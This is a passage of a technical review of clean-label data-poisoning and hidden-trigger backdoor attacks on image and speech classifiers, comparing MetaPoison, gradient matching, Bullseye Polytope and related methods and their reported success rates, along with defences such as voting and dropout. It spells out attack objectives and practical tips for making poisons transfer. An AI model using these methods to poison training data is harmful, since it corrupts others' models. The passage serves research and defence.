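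How the poisons work is less clear. Huang and colleagues followed one successful attack with 50 poisons and plotted the victim network's features in two dimensions. The two classes overlapped at the start and separated as training went on, while the target moved steadily from its own class towards the poisons' class. In the finished network's early layers, the poisons were among images of the target's class. The poisons and the target both moved to the poisons' class only in the last layer. They suggest that the poisons resemble the target so closely, at every level from edges upwards, that the network can't separate them. If so, a network that fits the poisons would also misclassify the target, as happens with frozen features, even though it learned its features from a new random start. But a two-dimensional plot of a single attack is only weak evidence for this.

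### Which parts of the method matter

Poisons made with one surrogate were ineffective, and success rose with the number of surrogates until it levelled off at around 24. This fits the researchers' results with the older attack by Muñoz-González and colleagues, which adjusts poisons against one set of starting weights. That attack raised the victim's error rate when the victim used the same starting weights, but had no effect otherwise.

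The restarts matter less, if at all. Average success was 60% with them and 51% without. Huang and colleagues call this improvement modest but significant. However, they report about 100 victim runs, and even if each figure comes from 100 runs, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five. A small effect would make sense, because even without restarts the poisons had to work on 24 surrogates with different starting weights, and restarts only made that sample larger.

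The 24 surrogates differ in both starting weights and training stage, so neither test shows which kind of variety the attacker needs. A reviewer also complained that it was hard to tell whether MetaPoison beat feature collision because it looks ahead in training or because it averages over many models. The failure with one surrogate shows that looking ahead is not enough. The researchers could have tested whether averaging is enough by giving feature collision the same 24 surrogates, but they report no such test.

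### Different training settings

An attacker is unlikely to know the victim's exact settings. Huang and colleagues therefore used one configuration (a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 125 and no regularisation) to make poisons for ten target birds, and trained ConvNetBN victims with other configurations. Each success rate below comes from 30 victims per bird.

| Change to the victim's training | Success rate |
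|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Learning rate 0.01 / 0.05 / 0.2 | 83% / 93% / 98% |
| Batch size 16 / 32 / 64 / 256 | 83% / 89% / 96% / 91% |
| Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 94% |
| Random crops and flips | 76% |

The researchers say they tested "regularizers", but their chart shows only weight decay and data augmentation. They did not test dropout here. Augmentation reduced the attack's success the most, but three quarters of the attacks still worked, even though the poisons were made without accounting for it.

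The type of network made a bigger difference. Poisons made on ResNet20 succeeded 72% of the time on ConvNetBN and 85% on VGG13, but poisons made on VGG13 succeeded only 26% of the time on ResNet20. However, the attacker can choose a surrogate whose poisons transfer well.

The hardest test used Google Cloud AutoML Vision, a commercial service that trains a model on whatever images the customer uploads. Google reveals neither the architecture nor the training procedure, so nobody outside the company can say whether the service used dropout. The researchers uploaded CIFAR-10 with dog images they had altered using ResNet20, and trained two models for each of ten target birds. At a budget of 0.5%, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded. That is about four successes in 20 models, so the true rate could be roughly 6% to 44%.

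Later tests of MetaPoison gave varying results. Geiping and colleagues ran it at a 1% budget against victims trained with augmentation, weight decay and a falling learning rate. It succeeded 35% of the time on a six-layer convolutional network and 42.5% on ResNet-18, even though they allowed larger pixel changes than the original experiments. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) reports 69.5% against undefended victims trained from scratch, with a standard error of about 9 points. The figures may be lower partly because the original victims were rather weak classifiers. Huang and colleagues' training curves for ResNet20 show accuracy on held-out images levelling off at about 80%, well below what standard training on CIFAR-10 achieves.

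### How much depends on the seed

Huang and colleagues tested how the seed affects one attack by training 72 ResNet20 victim models at each of three poison levels, all with the same target bird. Without poisons, the loss on the bird settled around 12, and every model classified the bird correctly. With 5% of the training set poisoned, the loss settled around −6, and nearly every model called the bird a dog. With 0.5% poisoned, the loss hovered around zero, so only some models made the error.

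This suggests a simple model in which the final loss on the target is $\mu+\eta$, where $\mu$ depends on the poisons and the target, and $\eta$ varies with the seed. The attack succeeds when $\mu+\eta<0$. The seed hardly affects whether the attack succeeds unless $\mu$ is close to zero. More poisons push $\mu$ down, so an attacker with enough of them can succeed with nearly every seed.

The six poison sets that split their 300 victims roughly in half were close to that balance point. The six sets' loss distributions overlapped almost perfectly, so the variation came almost entirely from the victims' training, not from the attacker's random choices. Oddly, 500 poisons drawn from a set of 5,000 worked better than 500 that the researchers had made as a complete set. The experiments that compared budgets used such subsets, so their success rates may be somewhat higher than an attacker would get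 by making only the poisons needed.

Other attacks on neural networks also vary between runs. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) describes a label-flipping attack on a network that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. With the starting weights and batch size fixed, changing only the order of the batches produced very different error rates. Changing only the starting weights also had large effects. To get stable results for their own attack, the researchers fixed the starting weights and stopped using batches, but an outside attacker can't make a victim train this way.

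The choice of target matters at least as much as the seed. Huang and colleagues used altered frog images to attack 20 airplane images, training at least a dozen victim models for each, and the success rate varied greatly between airplanes. Xu and colleagues looked for a way to predict such differences in gradient-matching attacks. They trained 100 clean models from different starting weights and recorded how often the models classified each test image correctly over 40 epochs. Attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the planes that the clean models classified correctly most often, and 93.83% of the time on those they classified correctly least often.

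An image whose label depends on chance in clean training tends to be easy to poison, partly because clean models sometimes give it the attacker's label without any poisoning. The relationship is much weaker away from the extremes. In a random sample of 200 plane images, the correlation between reliability and attack success was only −0.144.

### Would retraining or voting protect the victim?

Retraining once with a new seed doesn't help a victim who can't tell whether the first model was poisoned. For a given target and set of poisons, the new model is as likely as the old one to make the error the attacker wants. Regular retraining can even help an attacker who only needs the error to occur at some point. If each model has a 40% chance of making the error, there is about a 78% chance that at least one of three successive models will make it.

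The victim also can't identify a safe seed by checking accuracy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* compared many clean runs on two halves of a test set. After 64 epochs, the run that scored best on the first half was no better than average on the second. Since a high score on one set of images predicts so little about performance on others, it is unlikely to predict much about how the model will classify one unknown target.

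Voting looks more promising. A reviewer of Huang and colleagues argued that a simple ensemble of models could defend against any attack that succeeds less than half the time, including the one on Google's service. Suppose the victim trains 11 models on the same poisoned data with independent seeds, and accepts a label if at least six models agree on it. If each model calls the bird a dog with probability $p$, the attacker wins a majority with probability

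$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{11-k}.$$

This is about 25% for $p=40\%$, so voting helps the victim, but about 75% for $p=60\%$, where voting helps the attacker. When $p$ is exactly 50%, as it was for the bird in the 300-victim tests, voting has no effect.

The $p$ in this formula is the success rate for one target and one set of poisons. Published success rates usually pool many targets, and putting a pooled rate into the formula can give the wrong answer. Here are three ways for an attack to have a pooled success rate of 40%:

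| Success rate on individual targets | One model | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% on every target | 40% | 25% |
| 100% on four targets in ten, 0% on the rest | 40% | 40% |
| 70% on half the targets, 10% on the other half | 40% | 46% |

In the last case the victim trains 11 models and makes the attacker *more* successful on average.

The available results for individual targets suggest that voting would not help the victim much. More than half of the 900 attacks by Xu and colleagues succeeded under all eight seeds, and voting would stop almost none of those. It would probably stop most of the 17.44% that succeeded under three seeds or fewer. The remaining attacks succeeded under at least half of the seeds, so voting would tend to favour the attacker. Huang and colleagues told the reviewer that two of their ten birds were misclassified in all four runs on Google's service. If the other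 eight were never misclassified, the pooled rate would be 20%, and voting would not change it.

The reviewer's threshold of one half also applies only if the attacker needs an outright majority. With ten classes, a victim may take the most common label, so if five models vote "dog", three vote "bird" and three vote "cat", the answer is "dog". In one experiment, Huang and colleagues spread poisons over all ten classes, with a total budget of 10%, to give target birds each of the nine wrong labels in turn. The attacker's label received 40% to 50% of the votes on average, but for most of the nine labels that was more than any other class received.

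A more cautious victim could have a person look at any image that splits the vote. Xu and colleagues suggest checking for such disagreement on the images that are easiest to poison. This would catch attacks that depend on the seed, but it would also raise some false alarms, since clean models disagree about difficult images too. It would miss an attack that works under nearly every seed, because that attack would produce no disagreement.

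All of these schemes have the weakness that every voting model trains on every poison. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes voting schemes with a guarantee, which avoid this by training each model on a different part of the data. A small number of poisons can then influence only some of the votes.

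## How does gradient matching poison networks trained from scratch?

Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison, which averages over 24 surrogates, needs as much computation as almost 9,000 epochs of ordinary training to make one set of poisons. Their own attack, gradient matching, needs one trained surrogate and, by their account, about as much computation as one more epoch. It also worked more often. With 1% of CIFAR-10 altered and a bound of 16, 90% of newly initialised ResNet-18 victims gave the target the attacker's label. In a harder test by Schwarzschild and colleagues, with a bound of 8 and three types of network, its average success rate was 26%.

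### Dogs that train the network like a mislabelled bird

A bird photo labelled "dog" would mislead almost any network trained on it, but it affects training only through its gradient. If the gradients of the altered dog photos added up to the same gradient, the photos would have the same effect on training, and every label in the dataset would still be correct.

Geiping and colleagues considered it infeasible to match the gradient exactly at all the weights a victim passes through, because the size of gradients changes dramatically during training. They match only the direction. Write $g_t(\theta)$ for the gradient of the loss on the bird with the label "dog", and $g_p(\delta,\theta)$ for the sum of the altered dogs' gradients with their correct labels. The attacker minimises

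$$\mathcal{B}(\delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\langle g_t(\theta),\,g_p(\delta,\theta)\rangle}{\|g_t(\theta)\|\,\|g_p(\delta,\theta)\|},$$

which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposed. The attacker evaluates it at the weights of one network trained on clean data and adjusts only the pixels.

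Suppose a network has just two weights and the bird's gradient is $g_t=(3,4)$. Before the attack, the dogs' gradients add up to $(2,-1)$. The cosine is $(6-4)/(5\sqrt5)\approx0.18$, so $\mathcal{B}\approx0.82$. The attacker then changes the pixels until the gradients add up to $(1,1)$. Now the cosine is $7/(5\sqrt2)\approx0.99$ and $\mathcal{B}\approx0.01$.

The victim also trains on clean images, which usually push it toward classifying the bird correctly. Suppose the gradients of these images sum to $(1,-2)$. In a training step with learning rate 0.1, the loss for labeling the bird "dog" changes by about $-0.1$ times the inner product of $g_t$ with the total gradient. Without the attack, the total is $(3,-3)$, the inner product is $-3$, and the loss rises by about 0.3. With the altered dogs, the total is $(2,-1)$, the inner product is $2$, and the loss falls by about 0.2. The victim is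 now learning to call the bird a dog, although every label it trains on is correct.

Matching only the direction of the gradients worked better in practice than matching their size as well. On ResNet-18, the attack's success rate was 91% with direction alone and 61% with both. Matching both worked better on very narrow networks.

The pixel bound limits how closely the gradients can agree. With no bound and a single poison, the best poison is the bird photo itself, which makes the gradients agree at every setting of the weights. With a tight bound, the attacker has to rely more on how one network responds to faint patterns, and another network may respond differently. This is a good reason to expect the bound to matter a great deal when the attacker doesn't know the victim's seed.

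### What the descent proposition proves

Geiping and colleagues support the method with a proposition adapted from a classical result in optimisation. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ be the loss on the bird with the label "dog", $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ the victim's training loss, $\alpha_k$ the step size at step $k$ and $\gamma_k$ the angle between the two losses' gradients. Assume that $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ has a lower limit and that its gradient changes by at most $C$ times the distance the weights move. One step of gradient descent on the training loss then gives

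$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{k+1})\le\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k)-\alpha_k\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\|\cos\gamma_k+\alpha_k^2\,C\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\|^2 .$$

The middle term is the gain from alignment, and the last one allows for curvature. The loss on the bird therefore falls whenever

$$\alpha_k\,C<\cos\gamma_k\,\frac{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\|}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\|}.$$

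(The paper inverts this ratio in the proposition but prints it correctly in the proof.) The proposition means that if the gradients are aligned and the steps are small enough, ordinary training lowers the attacker's loss at every step.

The second half of the proposition adds the assumption that, from some step onwards, the cosine stays above a fixed positive number. Under this assumption, the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ shrinks to zero, so the victim ends at a stationary point of the attacker's loss.

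That conclusion needs a further condition, because the training gradient can shrink to zero before the attacker's gradient does. For example, suppose a network has a single weight $\theta$, a training loss of $\theta^2/2$ and an attacker's loss of $(\theta+1)^2/2$. If training starts at $\theta=3$ with step size 0.5, the two gradients, $\theta$ and $\theta+1$, always have the same sign, and the step-size condition always holds. Training converges to $\theta=0$, where the attacker's loss has fallen from 8 to 0.5 but its gradient is still 1. The remaining loss may not matter much to an attacker, who only needs the loss to fall far enough to change the label.

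The assumption that the gradients stay aligned is much stronger. The attacker aligns them only at the final weights of a surrogate trained on clean data. The victim starts from different random weights and trains on poisoned data for thousands of steps, and the attacker has not directly aligned the gradients at any of them. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that this is the proposition's strongest assumption. The proposition also describes descent on the full training loss, whereas the victims trained on random batches with momentum. It explains why the attack works if alignment carries over to new weights, but whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

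### Does alignment survive a new seed?

Geiping and colleagues trained a poisoned and a clean ResNet-18 and measured the cosine between the target's gradient and each batch's gradient, averaged over each epoch. The cosine was positive for both networks early on, then stayed positive for the poisoned network but turned negative for the clean one, so ordinary training was making the clean network less likely to choose the attacker's label.

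"Witches' Brew" treats the sign of the gradient alignment as more important than its size, since many batches contain one poison or none and the average over an epoch is bound to be small. That is reasonable, because small pushes in the same direction add up, as they did with MetaPoison. But the measurement compares only two networks, so it doesn't show how often alignment fails with other seeds or targets.

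*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) also tracked alignment, using gradient matching for a backdoor attack and comparing a clean network with two poisoned ones. One was trained with poisons from a basic version of the attack, which succeeds 34% of the time on average, and the other with poisons from an improved version, which succeeds 85% of the time. Alignment was far better with the improved version. This fits the idea that an attack succeeds to the extent that alignment lasts through the victim's training.

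It is surprising that one surrogate is enough, since MetaPoison's poisons were ineffective when Huang and colleagues made them on a single network. The reason is unclear because nobody seems to have compared gradient matching and MetaPoison using one surrogate and otherwise equal settings. The choice of objective clearly matters, though. When Geiping and colleagues replaced gradient matching with the feature-collision objective and kept the rest of their procedure, success on ResNet-18 fell from 90% to 1.25%.

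In the victim network, the poisons' features were spread out like those of clean images from their class, rather than clustered around the target's. So the attack can work without the network confusing a poison with the target, which feature collision requires.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In the main CIFAR-10 test, Geiping and colleagues made poisons for ten random cases, simulating the crops and flips used in the victims' training, and trained eight newly initialised ResNet-18 victims for each case. Of the 80 victims, 72 (90%) gave the target the chosen label, with a standard error across cases of about 4 percentage points. Accuracy on other images fell by only about 0.1 points, so a routine accuracy check would not reveal the attack.

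Older methods did better on a shallow six-layer network with a bound of 32 on pixel changes. Feature collision succeeded 53% of the time and Bullseye Polytope 79%, compared with 86% for gradient matching. Bullseye Polytope, a close relative of the convex polytope attack, makes poisons whose features are centred on the target's. Huang and colleagues had found that feature collision never worked from scratch, but they allowed much smaller pixel changes. Feature collision can evidently survive a new seed if the network is shallow and the changes are large.

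The success rate drops quickly as the attacker adds targets. With the budget fixed at 1%, the success rate was 65% per target for two targets and 36% for four. Raising the budget to 4% increased the rate for four targets to only 65%. Each target needs its own gradient direction, and random targets have little in common for the poisons to exploit.

For ImageNet, an attacker can download a trained network to use as the surrogate. Geiping and colleagues made a set of poisons in under four hours on one graphics processor, and estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days. Each case paired an image with an arbitrary wrong label, such as an otter with "Labrador retriever" or a burrito with "plunger". With a budget of 0.05% and a bound of 8, the attack succeeded against eight of ten newly initialised ResNet-18 victims, one for each case, so the true success rate could be anywhere from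 about 44% to 97%. The attack also worked on ResNet-50 and on MobileNetV2, whose standard version includes a dropout layer.

All the poisons come from the class that the attacker wants the network to assign to the target, so a small share of the dataset can be a large share of that class. On ImageNet, a budget of 0.05% is about 640 images, and a class has at most 1,300 training images, so the attacker altered about half of the Labrador images. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 1% is only a tenth of the class.

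Few attackers could control so much of one class. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied 14 of the dog pictures, and no source supplied more than nine for any other class. Attackers can reach more images by buying expired domains. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites a demonstration that someone could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image dataset this way. In a dataset of 400 million images, that would be 40,000 images, but they would be scattered over many subjects.

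The attack can succeed even if some of the poisons never reach the victim. In one ImageNet test, Geiping and colleagues randomly removed half of the victim's training data, poisons included, and the attack succeeded in all five runs. When they removed 70%, it succeeded in three of five.

### A weaker result on Google's service

Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google Cloud AutoML, the commercial service that Huang and colleagues had attacked with CIFAR-10. They made the poisons using ResNet-18, altered 0.1% of the dataset, and raised the perturbation bound to 32, four times the bound used for the 80% result.

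They trained five models on the same case, the otter and the Labradors. "Labrador retriever" was among the five most likely labels in every run but came first in only one, so by the usual definition the attack succeeded once in five runs. The true success rate for this otter could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%, and one target is weak evidence about others.

The poisons had some effect on a system whose architecture and training procedure the attacker didn't know. But even though the attacker altered about as many images as a whole class contains, an application that uses only the top label would have made the error the attacker wanted once in five trainings.

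### Why the benchmark figures are lower

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested six attacks under the same conditions. Every attacker could alter 500 CIFAR-10 images by at most 8 out of 255 and had to make the poisons on ResNet-18. The victims trained from scratch for 200 epochs, with random crops and flips. These are the success rates over 100 trials:

| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Average |
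|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 0% | 1% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 3% | 3% | 1% | 2.3% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 0% | 1% | 2% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1.7% |
| Gradient matching | 45% | 25% | 8% | 26.0% |

(The paper gives 2.7% as the average for the hidden-trigger backdoor, but its three figures average 1.7%.)

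The first five attacks hardly work here. A clean network that is 95% accurate gives a random image one particular wrong label about 0.6% of the time, so several of these scores are little better than with no attack. Turner and colleagues' clean-label backdoor had worked on networks trained from scratch when the trigger was visible. In the benchmark, the bound of 8 also applies to the trigger in the training images, which makes it very faint.

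The bound probably explains most of gradient matching's drop from 90% to 45% on the same type of network. The best evidence is in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which varied only the bound. At a 1% budget, gradient matching succeeded 73% of the time with a bound of 16, 35% with a bound of 8 and 10% with a bound of 4.

Architecture accounts for the rest of the fall, from 45% to 26%. The poisons work less well on MobileNetV2 than on ResNet-18, and rarely work on VGG11. An attacker can avoid much of this loss by using more varied surrogates. When Geiping and colleagues ran the benchmark themselves, they scored 8% on VGG11 with one ResNet-18 surrogate, but 35% with six surrogates, two of each architecture. The average rose from 30% to 41%. Four ResNet-18 surrogates with different seeds raised it only to 33%, so in this test an unfamiliar architecture hindered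 the attack more than an unfamiliar seed did.

Longer training may also weaken the poisons. The victims in the 90% result trained for 40 epochs, compared with 200 in the benchmark. He and colleagues trained theirs for 160 epochs and measured 73% success, which they attribute to the longer training. When they tested both 40 and 160 epochs, success was lower after 160. The choice of targets could still explain some of the gap, since the original figure is based on only ten.

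The ranking of the attacks isn't fixed either. Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained VGG16 networks from scratch on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%) and gradient matching in 8 of 25 (32%), a difference that could easily be chance. But Bullseye Polytope did far better than it had on CIFAR-10. Its task may have been easier, because the 250 poisons again amounted to half of a class, and the attacker and victim used the same architecture.

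### Preparing for the worst nearby network

Gradient matching relies on alignment at one set of weights. He and colleagues tried to make the poisons less dependent on that choice. They start from the set of all networks that fit the poisoned data well, any of which the victim might end up with, and ask for poisons that work even on the network in that set where they have the least effect. Finding that network is intractable, so they look only near one trained network $\theta^*$:

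$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*+v).$$

The inner part is a search for the small change $v$ to the weights that most increases the loss on the target. To a first approximation, this is a step of length $\rho$ along the gradient of that loss. The attacker takes the step, computes the target's gradient at the shifted weights, and aligns the poisons with that gradient. This steers the poisons away from fragile solutions, where a small shift in the weights can undo the misclassification.

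The change raised success in every setting that the researchers tried with a 1% budget and ResNet-18 victims trained from scratch:

| Bound | CIFAR-10, gradient matching | CIFAR-10, with the change | CIFAR-100, gradient matching | CIFAR-100, with the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72.9% | 80.1% | 90.2% | 91.6% |
| 8 | 35.4% | 48.4% | 62.1% | 86.8% |
| 4 | 10.3% | 16.7% | 11.3% | 31.6% |

Given the reported standard errors, the improvement on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 16 could be chance, but the improvements at a bound of 8 are too large for that. Poisons made on ResNet-18 also transferred better to other networks, with success at a bound of 16 rising from 69% to 75% on MobileNetV2 and from 43% to 48% on VGG11.

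The method achieves less than the formula suggests, because a victim trained with a new seed usually ends up far from $\theta^*$, outside the small radius that the method searches. Success peaked at a radius of about 0.1 and fell at larger radii. Averaging over eight surrogates still raised success from 80% to 87%, but it took ten times as much computation. Searching nearby therefore takes less computation than sampling more seeds, but only partly replaces it.

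### Retraining the surrogate on the poisons

Another mismatch is that the surrogate has seen only clean data, while the victim trains on the poisons and may learn to handle them differently. To address this, Souri and colleagues retrain the surrogate several times while making the poisons, each time on the current version.

Their attack is a backdoor with a hidden trigger, a small coloured patch. The attacker's loss is averaged over many images of one class, each with the patch added and labelled as the attacker's chosen class. The poisons come from the chosen class and differ from clean images only within the pixel bound. The patch never appears in the training data, so the attack depends on gradient alignment, much as a targeted attack does. In the attack by Turner and colleagues, by contrast, the victim could learn the trigger directly from the poisons.

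On CIFAR-10, with a 1% budget and a bound of 16, plain gradient matching made victims assign 34% of patched test images to the attacker's class. Retraining the surrogate four times raised this to 59%. Choosing the images with the largest gradients as poisons, without retraining, gave 63%. Doing both gave 85%. The gain from retraining suggests that much of the original failure came from how the victim's training responds to the poisons, which a surrogate trained only on clean data can't show.

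The usual limits still apply. Success fell to 37% with a perturbation bound of 8. Poisons made on one ResNet-18 worked about 30% of the time on MobileNetV2 and VGG11, although using surrogates of other types raised the average for unseen architectures to 54%. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 44% of the time with retraining and 22% without. Souri and colleagues warn that success varies widely between pairs of classes, with the attack working on almost every patched image for some pairs and very few for others.

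### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recently, Xu and colleagues found that the poison budget matters most for targets that clean networks classify reliably. With dog photos as targets and a 1% budget, the attack succeeded more than 96% of the time on both the most and the least reliably classified photos. When they cut the budget to 0.1%, or 50 images, success fell to 66% on the least reliably classified targets and 26% on the most reliably classified. An attacker with few poisons can therefore still often succeed by choosing a target that clean networks classify less reliably.

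Architecture also affects the results. On VGG-13, gradient matching always succeeded against the least reliably classified targets. Against the most reliably classified ones, it succeeded 9% of the time with one wrong label and 22% with another. The attacker knew the victim's architecture in these tests, so poor transfer can't explain the low success rates. Bullseye Polytope, which averages 2% success on the benchmark, succeeded about two thirds of the time on the easiest targets and never on the hardest. An attack with a low average success rate can therefore still be dangerous for particular images.

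Attackers who can use a trigger may not need a surrogate. *Checkerboard* (2026) uses general assumptions about natural images to derive a formula for a fixed pixel pattern, then adds the pattern to correctly labelled training images. The paper presents the pattern as a trigger for attacks that alter only a few images. Because the attacker trains no network to design the pattern, the poisons cannot overfit to a surrogate's seed. A targeted attack cannot use this method because its test image carries no added pattern. *SAGE* still uses gradient matching, feature collision and Bullseye Polytope as its three representative clean-label targeted attacks.

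## Does dropout stop poisoning?

Dropout probably does not stop poisoning on its own, although there is little direct evidence. In the closest published test, an attack on speech recognisers trained from scratch worked about as often with dropout as without it. A cleaner test would use the same clean-label poisons on models trained from scratch and vary only the dropout rate, but no published experiment seems to have done this.

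### Why dropout might weaken a poison

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) introduced dropout to stop units from becoming useful only in combination with particular other units. Dropout also reduces overfitting. In the paper's ImageNet network, two layers of 4,096 units each overfitted badly without dropout but greatly improved the results with it.

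Both effects could weaken a poisoning attack. A poison's faint pixel pattern may activate only a few units, and the network can't rely on units that dropout often turns off. A network that overfits less may also never learn a few hundred unusual images well enough for them to affect its predictions.

Some algebra supports the point about relying on a few units, at least in a simple case. Suppose a network's output is a sum of the units' outputs $h_j$ with weights $w_j$, and training fits it to a number $y$ by minimising the squared error. With drop probability $p$, the average loss over all masks is

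$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y-\sum_j w_j\tilde h_j\big)^2\Big]=\big(y-\sum_j w_jh_j\big)^2+\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2h_j^2 .$$

The last term is a penalty that grows when a few units supply most of the total contribution. If $p=0.5$ and the units must contribute 1 in total, the penalty is 1 when one unit supplies all of it and 0.01 when 100 units supply 0.01 each. So dropout discourages the network from relying on a single unit to recognise a poison, but hardly affects a pattern that many units each respond to slightly. Deep networks are more complicated, but the same reasoning suggests that dropout would only slightly weaken an attack spread over many units. Gradient matching aligns gradients across the weights of every layer, so its effect may well be spread out like this.

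By reducing overfitting, dropout could help either the attacker or the defender. Feature collision and the convex polytope attack work only if the victim fits the poisons, which dropout makes less likely. But gradient matching's poisons act through their gradients, and an image's gradient shrinks as the network learns to classify it. Dropout makes training images harder to fit, so these poisons might keep changing the weights for longer. Turner and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why random crops and flips strengthened their backdoor.

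### Why the noise mostly cancels

Dropout also adds noise to every training step. Noise that averages zero tends to cancel out over many steps, so a weak poison can still have an effect if the small changes it makes to the weights add up in a consistent direction.

Suppose each training step shifts the target's score towards the attacker's label by 0.01, and dropout adds independent noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. In any one step, the noise is typically ten times as large as the shift. But after $n$ steps, the total shift is $0.01\,n$, while the total noise has a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{n}$. The two are equal after 100 steps. After 10,000 steps, the total shift is 100 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, so the noise has almost no chance of cancelling the shift. The gradient-matching victim models on CIFAR-10 trained for more than 10,000 steps.

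Real training steps aren't independent, because each one starts from the weights the previous steps produced. A mask can therefore affect later steps even though the victim draws a new mask each time. If the noise in the example stayed the same for 100 steps at a time, its standard deviation after 10,000 steps would be 100, as large as the pull.

The example also assumes that the pull is fixed, but dropout changes what a network learns on average, as the penalty above shows. If dropout changed the pull from $+0.01$ to $-0.01$, the noise would cancel just as reliably, but the attack would fail. So the size of the noise matters less than whether dropout changes the average pull, which we can't determine by arithmetic.

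### Attackers use dropout too

The convex polytope attack surrounds the target's features with poisons. It would ideally use a huge number of surrogate networks, but each one takes up memory. Its designers got extra variety without adding surrogates by leaving dropout on while they made the poisons. At every step, dropout removed a different random set of units from each surrogate, so the poisons had to work on a slightly different network each time. The designers' largest set-up used 18 surrogates, three of each of six architectures.

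*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* offers one chart as evidence that this helped. In it, dropout lowered the attacker's loss on the victim networks for a single target. The paper doesn't compare success rates with and without dropout, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, identified a weakness in the convex polytope attack. Once the target's features are just inside the shape that the poisons form, the attacker's loss can't fall any further. The target therefore tends to stay near the edge, where a small difference in the victim's features can put it outside. Bullseye Polytope aims for the centre instead. With $k$ poisons and $m$ surrogates, it minimises

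$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|f^{(i)}(x_t)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}f^{(i)}(x_p^{(j)})\big\|^2}{\big\|f^{(i)}(x_t)\big\|^2},$$

so the poisons' average features have to match the target's. This also removes the slowest part of the calculation, the search for the best weighting of the poisons. When the victims retrained only their last layer, making five poisons took 47 minutes on average, compared with 1,002 for the older attack. When the victims fine-tuned all layers, the success rate was 18.25 percentage points higher than the older attack's, averaged over eight victim networks.

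Dropout noise is a bigger problem for Bullseye Polytope than for the convex polytope attack. The convex polytope attack can choose a new weighting of the poisons for each mask, but Bullseye Polytope has to match one point, which moves every time the mask changes. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore computed the poisons' features under three masks at each step and used the average. If the masks are independent, this reduces the standard deviation of the noise by about 42%. Averaging raised the success rate by another 8.5 points when the victims fine-tuned all layers. Using five masks instead of three added less than one point in the last-layer tests. Averaging did not help the convex polytope attack.

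Both versions of the attack used dropout, and the one that did 8.5 points better averaged away more of the dropout noise. The result shows that an attacker who uses dropout should average over several masks. It doesn't show that dropout helps attackers, because neither version ran without it.

These experiments also provide little evidence about victims that use dropout, because the eight victims in Bullseye Polytope's last-layer tests, like the convex polytope victims, were trained without it. Even so, some of them failed to fit some of the poisons. In a shorter version of the attack with five poisons, the victims classified only 84% of the poisons as labeled, and the attack succeeded 42.5% of the time. The attack might have failed more often against a victim that fitted its data even less closely.

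An attacker who expects the victim to use dropout can simulate it when crafting the poison, as easily as simulating random crops. Simulating crops and flips restored most of gradient matching's success against victims that used those augmentations. Whether simulating dropout would do the same against victims that use dropout is unknown.

### The closest test is on speech

Some of the same researchers later attacked models that did use dropout. In *VenoMave*, Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) poisoned spoken-digit recognition systems that the victim trains from scratch. The attacker wants the system to misclassify one particular recording, for example to recognise a spoken "eight" as "nine".

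In these systems, a small neural network assigns each short slice of audio to one of 95 states, which roughly correspond to parts of words. A separate language model then turns the sequence of states into digits, so the attacker has to change the classification of several slices in a row. VenoMave uses Bullseye Polytope's objective to make a group of poisons for each slice. In every round, the attacker retrains eight surrogates from scratch on the current poisons with new seeds. On average, the attacker altered 25 seconds of audio, or 0.17% of the training set.

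Aghakhani and colleagues note that earlier clean-label experiments typically left dropout off. Those experiments involved fine-tuning, where a sensible victim usually overfits a small training set on purpose. A victim who trains from scratch often has no such reason, so the researchers tested the same poisons on networks with a dropout rate of 0.2 after the first hidden layer. These are the success rates over 30 targets:

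| Victim's network | No dropout | Dropout of 0.2, with other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, of 100 and 200 units | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Three hidden layers of 100 units | 83.3% | 86.7% |

Each target accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so the largest difference in the table is two targets. The 86.7% without dropout is also somewhat inflated, because the published algorithm trains a trial victim after each round and stops as soon as that victim makes the error, which gives the attacker several tries. In the other two rows, 49 of 60 attacks succeeded without dropout and 52 of 60 with it. Even if all these trials were independent, the results would be consistent with anything from dropout lowering success by about 8 points to raising it by about 18.

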